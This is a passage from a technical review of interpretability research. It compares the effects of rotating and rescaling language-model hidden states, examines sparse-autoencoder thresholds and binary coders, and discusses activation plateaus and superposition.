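At γ = 0.7, making the state 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of 1.8 but changed the task metric by less than two points. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls the model's stability.

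But the factor of 1.8 comes from models that are already broken, with perplexities 84 and 152 times the normal value. The task gain was also smaller at γ = 0.7 than at γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.3, where steering had already achieved most of its gain, the extra length improved perplexity by about 1%. At usable steering strengths, length made little difference in this experiment.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm acts as a kind of capacity, so that forcing a strong concept into a state of fixed length leaves less room for everything else. But normalization gives the next block the same input whether β is 1 or 1.2, so the benefit of a longer state must come from how later updates combine with it. Perhaps later blocks produce faulty updates because they receive a badly distorted state, and a longer state dilutes those updates. If so, the benefit should shrink as the steered layer moves toward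 the end of the network, and vanish when steering is applied just before the final normalization. Aparin and Gaintseva steered each model at only one depth, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

Two of their comparisons are also hard to reconcile. Both compare methods that produce states with the same direction but different lengths. In the first, token-by-token addition did much less damage than spherical steering at high γ. In the second, they added one fixed αd to all tokens, and shrinking the states back to their original norms afterward made almost no difference.

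How a method spreads its effect across tokens also seems to matter. Turning every token's state by the same angle raised perplexity far more than adding a fixed vector and then restoring the norm, even though both methods preserve length. One possible reason is that the first token's state is often extremely long. Adding a fixed vector therefore barely turns it, while a fixed rotation turns it as much as any other token's state.

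Other steering researchers still restore the norm as a precaution. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a consistent and sizeable benefit from combining this with a second safeguard, which keeps the feature's strength within a set range. The experiment switched both safeguards on and off together, so the benefit may have little to do with length.

### Rotating and rescaling by the same distance

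Suppose turning a state by 10 degrees does more harm than making it 10% longer. This could mean that direction matters more, or merely that the turn was the bigger change. Vardhan and Teja tried to remove this ambiguity by moving the state the same distance δ in both cases. To rescale a state of norm r, they multiplied it by

s = 1 ± δ/r

choosing the sign at random. To rotate it, they picked a random unit vector v at right angles to h and computed

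h′ = cos θ · h + r · sin θ · v, with θ = arccos(1 − δ² / (2r²))

The second formula holds because turning a vector of length r by an angle θ moves its tip by 2r · sin(θ/2). If a state has norm 20 and δ = 5, one can either change its length by 25% or turn it by 14.4 degrees.

They applied these changes to every token at each of layers 8 to 15 in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. Norms in these layers typically lie between 15 and 25. They measured prediction loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on 200 sentence pairs that test subject-verb agreement, where the model should give "The dogs run" a higher probability than "The dogs runs". The unaltered model had a loss of 4.107 and an accuracy of 89.5%.

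| Distance δ | Added loss, rescaling | Added loss, rotation | Ratio | Accuracy lost, rescaling | Accuracy lost, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

Rotation always harmed prediction more than rescaling did, but the ratio depends heavily on δ. Going from δ = 1 to δ = 2 multiplied the damage from rescaling by almost five and that from rotation by less than three. At large distances, rotation can't add much more loss because the model is already predicting very badly. The figure of 42.9 therefore applies to one small step size and isn't a general measure of how much more direction matters than length.

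At larger distances, rescaling also stops being a pure change of length. If δ is greater than r, choosing the minus sign makes s negative, which reverses the vector. For example, a state of norm 15 with δ = 20 would point backwards at a third of its original length. Repeated reductions can also lead to a change of direction at smaller distances. Three reductions of 5 in a row take a norm of 20 down to 5, ignoring whatever the layers add in between, and the next update can then greatly change the direction of this short state.

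At δ = 5, rotation raised the model's perplexity from about 60 to about 2,600, yet the model still chose the verb that agreed with the subject almost as often as before. Rescaling raised perplexity only to about 120 but cut agreement accuracy to 69.1%. Vardhan and Teja compare this to a double dissociation in neuropsychology, where one injury impairs one ability and a different injury impairs another. They infer that direction and length have partly separate roles, and that length helps the model process syntax.

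A more mundane possibility is that the random signs shift the test's results for reasons unrelated to grammar. The test compares the probabilities of two sentences, and this comparison can change if the signs lengthen the states of one sentence and shorten those of the other. Vardhan and Teja draw the sign at random for each perturbation, but they don't specify whether the two sentences in a pair share the same draws. They also test only one grammatical phenomenon.

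Their explanation is that a token's norm reflects its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The correlation between the two was statistically significant but small (0.142), so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotation left it at 0.126. But random rescaling adds noise to the norm, so it would weaken any correlation with the norm whether or not the model used it.

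### What the repair experiments recovered

To find out how the damage spreads, Vardhan and Teja ran the unaltered model and saved the outputs of its attention blocks. They then ran the altered model with the saved outputs substituted for its own. If the damage works by disrupting attention, this should undo part of it. They repeated the experiment with the outputs of the LayerNorm steps in layers 8 to 15.

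| Repair in Pythia-410M, δ = 5 | Rotation damage recovered | Rescaling damage recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean attention outputs | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Clean LayerNorm outputs | 13.7% | 29.9% |

Vardhan and Teja conclude that errors in direction spread largely through attention, while errors in length spread partly through LayerNorm. The attention result also held in the larger Pythia-1.4B, where the repair recovered 23.8% of the damage from rotation and 2.0% of that from rescaling.

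The LayerNorm result is hard to interpret the way they suggest. LayerNorm discards length, so rescaling a state doesn't change the output of the first LayerNorm that reads it, and nothing there needs repair. The repair can only help later in the network, after ordinary updates have been added to the rescaled state and changed its direction. It therefore probably undoes damage from changes in direction that began as changes in length.

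Clean LayerNorm outputs give every block in layers 8 to 15 its normal input, so those blocks write their normal updates. Around 70% of the damage from rescaling and 86% of the damage from rotation still remained. This damage must have reached the later layers in the residual stream itself, which fits the earlier argument that length matters through the sum that the blocks add to.

### The reversal in TinyLlama

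Vardhan and Teja repeated the comparison in other model families, and only some of the results held. In OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm, rotation again harmed prediction more than rescaling did, by a factor of 32.7 at δ = 2. But repairing attention now recovered more of the damage from rescaling (34.4%) than from rotation (27.0%). In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, even the main result reversed at small distances, where rescaling harmed prediction about five times as much as rotation did.

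They suspect that the type of normalization is responsible, which would be a serious limitation because most current open models use RMSNorm. But both types discard length, and Gupta and colleagues showed that they have nearly the same effect on real hidden states.

Later experiments on models with RMSNorm also suggest the opposite, that changing direction affects the output more than changing length. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, came closest to a replication. Guda set aside a few directions closely tied to the next token and altered the rest of the hidden state, which spans thousands of dimensions, at an early layer. One intervention shuffled its entries and flipped their signs at random, which keeps the length but destroys the direction. The other halved its length. Across ten instruction-tuned models, including Llama, Gemma,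 Qwen and Mistral models, scrambling shifted the next-token probabilities by an average KL divergence of 2.846 nats and halving by 0.047, a ratio of about 60. (KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical.) When the models wrote full responses, 38.8% were identical to the originals after halving and 6.1% after scrambling.

Guda's two changes differ in size, though. Scrambling leaves the vector nearly at right angles to the original, which moves it by about 1.41 times its original length, while halving moves it by half that length. Scrambling therefore moves the vector about 2.8 times as far. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so size alone could make the divergence from scrambling about 8 times as large. These changes are too large for that rule to be exact, but direction probably still matters much more than length after accounting for size.

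He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, edited the updates that blocks add to the hidden state rather than the whole state. They split each update into a part parallel to the current state, which changes only its length, and a perpendicular part, which turns it. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the perpendicular part from attention updates raised perplexity by tens of thousands, and removing it from MLP updates raised it by millions. Removing the parallel part from all attention updates lowered the average score on seven benchmarks only from 61.6% to 59.2%. Performance was more sensitive to changes in the parallel part of MLP updates, collapsing quickly when they amplified or reversed it.

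They also trained models from scratch after removing the part of each attention update that is parallel to the state. A model with 2.7 billion parameters trained this way averaged 60.9% on six benchmarks, slightly better than the standard version's 60.2%. So models seem to work about as well when attention can't adjust length directly, at least if they are trained that way from the start.

*Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) tested length more directly in small looped models by keeping the states from growing longer with each loop while letting their direction change. After four loops, the states were only 40 to 55% as long as usual, but loss rose by no more than 0.0005 in models that apply RMSNorm before each prediction.

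None of these experiments repeats the TinyLlama test, but together they make it unlikely that RMSNorm in general reverses the result. The choice of δ may partly explain the TinyLlama result. A step of δ = 2 is small for a state of norm 20 but as large as the state itself for a state of norm 2, and Vardhan and Teja give typical norms only for Pythia-410M. If many of TinyLlama's states had norms below δ, rescaling would have reversed the direction of some of them. Setting δ to a fixed percentage of each state's norm would avoid this problem.

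### Is equal distance a fair match?

Matching distances is better than comparing an arbitrary rotation with an arbitrary rescaling. But it assumes that a step of a given length is an equally big change in every direction, and for a neural network it isn't. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive what a small change x to a hidden state does to the model's prediction:

KL divergence ≈ ½ · xᵀGx, with G = JᵀHJ

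The matrix J describes how the final hidden state responds to a change at the current layer, and H describes how the next-token probabilities respond to a change in the final state. Two changes of equal length can have very different effects, depending on their directions relative to G.

Rescaling has no effect just before the final normalization, so the ratio of rotation damage to rescaling damage would be infinite there. The ratio that Vardhan and Teja measured therefore depends on which layers they chose as well as on δ.

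Ordinary distance is also a poor guide in practice. Wang and colleagues steered three models toward particular verb forms, such as "running" instead of "run", once using G and once treating all directions alike. For the same change in verb form, ignoring G caused more unwanted change in other predictions, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. He and colleagues compared two ways of removing length-related parts of attention. In Qwen3-0.6B, one method changed the blocks' output by 49% of its norm and the other by 25%. The method with the larger change did less harm in Qwen3-1.7B, where it left a benchmark average of 60.1%, against 59.2% for the other.

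Vardhan and Teja acknowledge this weakness. In their experiment with δ = 5, rotated states were 35.9 away from their normal positions by layer 15, and rescaled states only 12.7. They take this as evidence that the network treats the two kinds of error differently, which seems right. But it also means the match holds only where the interference starts.

One could also match the two changes by how much real states vary. If norms in Pythia vary by about 8%, as they do in the Llama and Qwen models, then changing a norm of 20 by 5 moves it roughly three standard deviations, which few ordinary sentences would do. Part of the damage to agreement could then come from the unusual length itself, and that part wouldn't show that the model uses normal differences in length to process grammar.

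Comparing rotations and length changes of equal distance shows only which does more harm per unit of distance, at the layers and in the model tested. In the Pythia and OPT models, rotation clearly raises prediction loss more.

### What random rotations reveal about real features

A random rotation barely changes the strength of any particular feature. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with a given feature direction. If a state of norm 20 has strength 4 along d, a random rotation with δ = 5 will typically leave that strength between about 3.7 and 4.0. Moving the state the same distance along d would raise it to 9. The harm in Vardhan and Teja's experiment must therefore come from small errors in a great many features at once.

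Random directions probably understate how sensitive models are to real features. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved hidden states in GPT-2 Small by equal distances along different kinds of directions. Directions that sparse autoencoders had identified as features changed the output more on average than completely random ones. Differences between pairs of real hidden states, which should be mixtures of real features, also changed it more than completely random directions.

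Aparin and Gaintseva found weak evidence of the same effect. They kept the state's norm and the steered concept's relative strength fixed, and rotated only the rest of the state by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by 15 to 21% for random directions, depending on which way they turned the state, and by 32 to 43% for the directions along which real states vary most. Each figure is an average of only two cases.

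These experiments leave the main question open for safety-relevant features such as refusal. A random rotation of 10 degrees might have little effect on a model's answer, while a much smaller move along the refusal direction changes it. A large move along a feature that later layers don't use might also have little effect. Vardhan and Teja mention rotations toward known features as future work.

### Length is not strength

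A concept's strength can still matter even if the norm carries no information about the concept. As the earlier worked example showed, strengthening a feature changes the angle, and a probe given only the norm can't detect this change.

Suppose a concept has strength 4 in one group of texts and strength 6 in another, with everything else the same. In the example state, the relative strength rises from 0.20 to 0.29, but the norm rises only from 20 to about 20.5. If norms vary by 8% for other reasons, the best cutoff on the norm would put about 56% of the texts in the right group. That is within the range Aparin and Gaintseva measured, so their norm-only results are compatible with a concept that is 50% stronger in one group than in the other.

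Even the probe results on normalized states are evidence that feature strength matters. Such a probe computes ⟨w, h⟩/r. If its weights w point along the feature direction, this value is proportional to relative strength, so the probe can succeed only if relative strength differs between the two groups. The steering results add causal evidence, since raising relative strength from 0.1 to 0.3 with the norm held fixed increased the average task gain from 1.6 to 6.0 points. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that concepts lie in the direction of the hidden state, and that direction includes how strong each concept is relative to everything else in the state.

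## Whether features are on or off or come in degrees

Strength is a matter of degree, but people who use features often want a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a request contains the harm feature. That requires a threshold θ. A feature is present in a hidden state if its strength exceeds it:

present if a > θ

Whether a feature counts as present depends on the choice of θ. Karne's harm readings, for instance, averaged 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above the benign mean for harmful requests that the model answered and at least 3.1 for those it refused. If θ is one standard deviation, the harm feature is present in the average request of either kind, but if θ is two, it is present only in the average refused request. If benign readings follow a bell curve, about 16% of benign requests would also exceed the lower threshold, and about 2% would exceed the higher one.

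A probe's threshold depends on its weights and on how sure its user wants to be. The output σ(⟨w, h⟩ + b) exceeds 0.5 exactly when ⟨w, h⟩ > −b. If w points along d and has length 2, and b = −6, the probe detects the feature whenever a > 3, as in the earlier example state with strength 4. If the user requires a probability of 90%, a must exceed 4.1, so the same state no longer counts as containing the feature. The fitted b also shifts with the share of positive examples in the training data.

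A model may have its own thresholds, feature strengths below which its later layers hardly respond, but only experiments on the model's behavior can locate them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, but this definition doesn't specify the value at which a concept counts as present.

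### How SAEs set their cutoffs

An SAE feature counts as active if its activation value is above zero, so the cutoff depends on the step that sets low values to zero. In the original design, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the activations. Take the simplest case, a hidden state that contains one feature in the amount x, and an SAE that already has the right direction. The loss for an activation value f is

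(x − f)² + λf

which is smallest at f = x − λ/2, or at f = 0 if x is below λ/2. With λ = 2, the SAE turns an amount of 10 into 9, an amount of 4 into 3, and an amount of 0.8 into 0. This underestimate, called shrinkage, takes the largest proportion from the weakest features.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the problem to the encoder doing two jobs at once, detecting which features are active and estimating how large they are. The penalty is useful for detection but biases the estimate. Their Gated SAE therefore computes the two separately:

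f = 1[gate > 0] · max(0, magnitude)

The first factor is 1 if the gate is open and 0 otherwise, and the penalty applies only to the gate. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, shrinkage disappeared, and in typical settings the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. Raters who didn't know which design a feature came from found the two designs about equally interpretable. But they looked mainly at each feature's highest activations, so we can learn little from their ratings about weak activations.

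If the gate and the magnitude share the same weights up to a scale factor, the whole encoder reduces to a single function with a jump in it, called JumpReLU:

f = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the value the encoder computes before the cutoff. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) trains SAEs of this form directly, with a learned θ for each feature and a penalty on the number of active features instead of their total size. In the one-feature case, including the feature now adds λ to the loss and leaving it out adds x², so the best cutoff is √λ. With λ = 4, the SAE records every amount above 2 in full and every amount below 2 as zero. Real thresholds don't match this formula exactly because features overlap, but they still depend on λ, the penalty a researcher sets for each active feature. The calculation doesn't include the strength at which the language model starts to use the feature.

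TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations on each token instead of applying a fixed threshold, so they can keep an activation of 4 on one token and drop it on another where k other features are stronger. A harm feature in a long, complicated request could be dropped this way without getting any weaker.

Researchers still use several of these designs. Anthropic's team described switching to JumpReLU with learned thresholds in an early 2025 post on its Transformer Circuits Thread, while *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares five variants, including the original one, TopK and JumpReLU. Researchers sometimes add their own cutoff as well. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), for example, passes activations through JumpReLU and then selects features with a second threshold. Two teams can therefore disagree about whether a feature is present in the same hidden state even if neither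 has made a mistake.

### The case for on-off features

Thresholds would do little harm if features were either on or off, with small readings that are mostly noise and large ones that all mean the same thing. Some evidence suggests features work this way. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the strong activations all fitted the feature's proposed meaning well, though the researchers had picked features that were easy to interpret. They also observed that rounding weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse, as we'd expect if weak activations carry little information.

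Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature that is interpretable only when it activates strongly. It comes from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. They sorted the feature's activations by size into ten equal groups. In the top seven groups, the feature responded to documentation text inside Python code, while in the bottom three it responded to a wide range of text unrelated to code.

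Jack Lindsey tested how feature activations affect a model's predictions in a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of April 2024. He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer model. Wherever a feature was active, he either set its activation to zero or doubled it, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. Both changes move the hidden state by the same distance, in opposite directions. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that, in this experiment, removing a feature hurt performance significantly more than doubling it. If later layers respond only to whether a feature is on, removing it should affect the predictions but doubling it should not.

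Normalization contributes a little to this asymmetry. In the example state with norm 20 and strength 4, removing the feature turns the state by 11.5 degrees, while doubling its strength turns the state by 10.7 degrees.

A bigger problem is that a feature with no threshold can produce the same result. Suppose a model chooses between two next tokens, and a feature adds 2 to the score of one of them, which gives that token a probability of 88%. Suppose the model is also well calibrated, so this token is right 88% of the time. Removing the feature makes the choice 50–50 and raises the average loss by 0.33. Doubling it makes the model overconfident, at 98%, and raises the loss by 0.13. Removal raises the loss two and a half times as much as doubling does, even though the feature's effect on the score is proportional to its strength.

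Lindsey's other result is harder to explain this way. According to Giglemiani and colleagues, dampening a feature changed the model's output almost as much as removing it. In the two-token example, by contrast, halving the feature has only a fifth of the effect of removing it. Unless the dampening was severe, later layers seem to respond sharply when a feature falls below its usual value. That fits either an on-off feature whose threshold is just below its normal strength or a graded feature with a steep response in that range. An average over many features can't distinguish the two.

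### What binary SAEs gained and lost

If features are either on or off, an SAE that records only whether each feature is on should lose very little. Quirke and colleagues built one by taking a TopK encoder and replacing every surviving activation with 1, so each feature adds either a fixed vector or nothing. They worried that in ordinary SAEs, the exact size of an activation could carry information that no description of the feature accounts for.

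They trained binary and continuous versions on SmolLM2, a family of small open language models, and focused on transcoders. To score a feature, they had a Llama 3.1 model describe it from examples across its whole range of activation, then use the description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. The full range matters because testing only the strongest examples would hide the problem that binarizing was supposed to solve.

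In the 135-million-parameter model, the binary features were at least as interpretable as the continuous ones at every layer and setting tested. But when the team substituted the transcoders' outputs for the model's own, the binary version raised the model's prediction loss more than the continuous version did. So the discarded feature strengths contained information that the model needed.

The gain in interpretability disappeared when the team weighted features by how often they fire. Some binary features fired extremely often, the most frequent on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. In the continuous transcoder at the same layer, no feature fired on more than 10% of tokens. A plain average counts every feature equally, so a few very frequent features barely change it. If 99 features score 0.9 and each fires on 0.1% of tokens, while one feature scores 0.4 and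 fires on half of all tokens, the plain average is about 0.9 but the frequency-weighted average is 0.48.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that training moved information that weak activations used to carry into these constantly active features. They call their result negative and don't recommend binary coders for most purposes. But a single run on the larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model gave a different result. The scores below run from 0 to 1. In the detection test, the Llama model predicts whether a passage activates the feature, and in the fuzzing test it predicts whether a highlighted token does.

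| SmolLM2-1.7B, average of four layers | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The binary version still scored higher here after weighting, although its lead in detection shrank from 0.17 to 0.03. Binary features also did well in a test of whether a classifier can recognize a concept from a few features. After extra fine-tuning of both kinds of transcoder for the small model, the binary ones scored 2.5 to 7.4 points higher at three of the four layers and 5.1 points lower at the first. Knowing whether features are on or off may therefore often be enough to recognize a concept, even if it isn't enough to reproduce the model's computation.

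The very frequent features may not be an unavoidable result of binarizing either. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its binary design suppresses the constantly active features seen in an ordinary SAE. It attributes this partly to measuring activation by "burstiness". If that measure discounts features that are usually on, as its name suggests, some of the improvement may come from the way activation is measured. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) disputes that frequent features are a defect. It calls features active on more than 10% of tokens "dense" and regards them as real. When a feature is nearly always on, its presence carries almost no information, so any useful information has to be in how strongly it is active.

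Graded concepts also may not explain all the extra prediction loss from binarizing. A binary TopK coder adds exactly k fixed vectors on every token, so it can't directly scale its whole output, and some of its error could come from differences in overall length. Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous features, since some concepts are naturally discrete and others aren't.

### Binarizing the model itself

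An SAE describes a finished model, so a binary SAE could fail just because it describes the model poorly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, binarized parts of the model itself. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit connects to only a few others, so its role is easier to identify. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they found the smallest circuit, or set of units, that could do the task to a fixed standard.

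To test whether sizes mattered, they gave each unit in a circuit two permitted values, ℓ and r, and replaced its activation x by

ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

They introduced the step gradually, starting from the unaltered activation, and measured how much worse the circuit became at its task. Circuits for many of the tasks still worked. The results were noisy, but performance tended to drop less in models with more total parameters and the same number of nonzero ones. Each task has only two possible answers, so on-off units probably do better on these tasks than they would at writing free text.

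Gao and colleagues could also interpret some units that did not fit two values. One had three distinct levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Others, which attention uses to find earlier tokens, had values that grew steadily through the text, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens. A threshold would erase the difference between one level of nesting and two, or between a recent token and a distant one.

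The list-counting circuit uses a graded feature to reach a yes-or-no decision. Its task is to predict whether one or two closing brackets should come next, and it works in three steps:

1. The model marks each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the residual stream, where its size stands for the depth of nesting.
3. A later attention head switches on only if this value is large enough, and the model then predicts a double bracket.

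The average in step 2 falls as a list gets longer, even if the number of opening brackets stays the same. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.15 would distinguish them. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, and the circuit would treat the nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model, which began to choose a single bracket as nested lists got longer. The errors varied with the size of the depth signal. Ordinary models of similar ability, without sparse weights, failed in the same way.

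This is a clear case of a feature that is present but too weak. A sensitive probe might well find the depth signal in a long list, but the signal is too weak for the later head to work properly. Other tokens dilute it, which is different from the dilution by norm growth described earlier. Nobody has shown that harm or refusal features depend on averages of this kind. If one did, a long and mostly harmless prompt could weaken it.

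Gao and colleagues also describe a stricter standard for calling a feature on-off, taken from a method called causal scrubbing. All the "on" values of a truly on-off feature mean the same thing, so replacing one with any other that occurs in real text shouldn't affect performance. Their models met this standard on some tasks but not all. This test is better than comparing removal with doubling because it keeps the feature on and within its normal range.

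### What a weak activation can mean

Even if a feature comes in degrees, a low reading can have several causes, and the right response depends on the cause. If a harm feature is weak because the user's intent is unclear, strengthening it could make the model refuse innocent requests. A low reading can also come from overlap with another feature, in which case the harm feature may not be present at all.

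A feature may activate weakly because the text is only loosely related to its main subject. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for transit infrastructure, such as trains, tunnels and bridges, that also responded weakly to assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through. One could test this explanation by comparing activation with independent ratings of relevance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024 describes getting such ratings by asking Claude to rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a concept is to a passage. If the explanation is right, activation should rise steadily with the rating, even among passages whose meaning is clear.

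If a text mentions "the bridge" in San Francisco without naming it, a weak activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature could reflect uncertainty about which bridge is meant. In that case, adding an earlier sentence that identifies the bridge should push the activation close to its usual maximum or to zero. If the weak activation instead represented a faint concept, it would stay weak, since there would be no uncertainty to resolve. One could also check, across many ambiguous texts, whether the feature's activation level matches how often the text turns out to be about the Golden Gate Bridge.

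**Interference.** In a text about drug dosages, a strong medicine feature could produce a weak poisoning reading only because the two directions overlap. The poisoning reading should then rise and fall in proportion to the medicine feature, and subtracting the medicine feature's contribution should remove it. Interference also affects the model, because a later layer that reads the poisoning direction picks up the same unwanted signal. Templeton and colleagues note that overlap could make it harder for the model to activate features on exactly the right examples.

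A feature's weak activations may represent **a different concept** from its strong ones. The Python documentation feature is a possible example, because it activates weakly on ordinary text with no link to code. One could test this by writing a description from the weak activations alone and checking whether it predicts new ones. If it does, the feature has a second meaning. If no description works, the weak activations are more likely to be noise or interference. A second meaning may also come from the SAE rather than the model. *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that SAEs with too few features merge concepts that tend to occur together. If that happened here, a larger SAE should split the feature in two.

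If the second meaning is in the model, later layers need some way to tell it from the first. Weak and strong activations add the same vector in different amounts, so only the amount and the other active features can distinguish them. Some evidence suggests that combinations of features matter. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial hidden states for GPT-2 Small out of SAE features. The model's response to these states was closer to its response to real ones when the chosen features had the same similarities to each other as features in real states.

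A weak activation without a clear meaning may still affect what the model does. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by how interpretable they were and divided them into groups that fired about equally often. Removing a group raised the model's loss by nearly the same amount each time, except for two groups of highly interpretable features. Because they removed whole features, they didn't test the weak activations of features that are otherwise interpretable. Repeating the experiment on the lowest activations of a continuous SAE would show directly whether a model uses them.

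## Why small changes to a feature often have no effect

An SAE's cutoff depends on choices its builders make, but language models seem to have thresholds of their own. When researchers push a hidden state in some direction, the later layers often respond very little until the push passes a certain size, then respond strongly. The flat part of this response is called an activation plateau. It is one possible reason a probe can detect a feature that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

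### Turning a hidden state step by step

A typical plateau experiment works like this:

1. Run the model on a short text and save the last token's hidden state h at an early layer.
2. Turn h by a small angle toward a chosen direction, keeping its norm the same.
3. Put the turned state in place of the original and run the remaining layers.
4. Measure how much a late hidden state or the next-token prediction has changed.
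5. Repeat with larger angles.

The rotation works as in Vardhan and Teja's experiment, but it can turn the state toward any direction, including a feature direction. Turning the earlier example state, with norm 20 and strength 4, toward d by 10 degrees raises its strength to about 7.3, and turning it by 40 degrees raises its strength to about 15.7.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took hidden states from GPT-2 Small as it processed ten-token snippets of web text, and turned them toward random points with the same mean and covariance as real states. The model's prediction barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, then changed quickly. When they started from an artificial state, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, the prediction began to shift immediately. So the flat region, or plateau, surrounds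 states the model produces from text, not every point in activation space.

They also found that turning a state toward another real state ended the plateau sooner than turning it toward a random point. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because the choice of random baseline may explain much of the difference.

Some tiny changes can grow despite plateaus. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied disturbances the size of rounding errors, far smaller than a turn of several degrees. The early layers rapidly amplified some of these disturbances, while others died out completely.

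### Stable regions between prompts

Another way to find a plateau is to move from one real hidden state to another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the last token's state after the first layer with a blend of the two states, A and B:

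A + t(B − A), with t going from 0 to 1

For pairs like this one, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output barely changes stable regions. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which they take as a sign that both states lie in the same region. But they divide each curve by the total change between the two prompts, so a straight line can represent a very small change.

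The team then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. Models with random weights showed almost straight lines, so models learn the plateaus.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. The exception may be due to their method, because a later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by turning hidden states toward chosen directions.

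### How the plateau builds up

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large build up over many layers rather than arising in a single one. Each layer makes the response a little flatter on both sides of the boundary and steeper at the boundary itself, so the plateau becomes clearer as more layers separate the change from the measurement. Earlier layers contribute somewhat more than later ones.

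Holding the output of the attention blocks constant while moving from one state to the other made little difference, but holding the output of the MLP blocks constant removed the plateaus entirely. The basic experiment produced almost identical curves on the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed LayerNorm. Plateaus therefore don't require normalization, although the altered model may have learned another way to produce them.

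An MLP block can act as a filter because its neurons respond nonlinearly, and a neuron may output almost nothing until its input exceeds some level. Vaintrob (2026), in *In search of natural features*, compares this to a noise gate, which passes loud sounds and mutes quiet ones. In preliminary experiments on one MLP block of GPT-2 Small, he scored each direction by how much more the block amplifies a signal along it when the signal is strong than when it is weak. SAE features scored higher than the directions of ordinary hidden states. A search for the highest scores kept ending at the same four directions, which corresponded to the word "the", spaces, continuations of words, and abstract nouns, none of which are related to safety.

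### Why a crowded model would filter out faint signals

A model can represent more features than its hidden states have dimensions if the features' directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. The drawback is the interference described earlier, but among thousands of features.

Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and the model uses 20,000 features with random directions. Two such directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. If 100 features are active, each with strength 10, the reading for an absent feature includes 100 contributions of about 0.16 with random signs. Together they typically come to √100 × 0.16, or about 1.6. Nearly 20,000 absent features each get a false reading of roughly this size.

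Now suppose the next block ignores every reading below a cutoff. The table assumes that the false readings follow a bell curve.

| Cutoff | Absent features that pass | Chance that a real feature of amount 3 passes | Chance that a real feature of amount 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 9,950 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | about 2,000 | 74% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | about 14 | 10% | 99.9% |

A cutoff of 5 removes almost all the interference and keeps almost all the strong features, but it also discards nine in ten real features with a strength of 3. The block can't avoid this loss using a single reading, because a weak feature and interference can produce exactly the same number.

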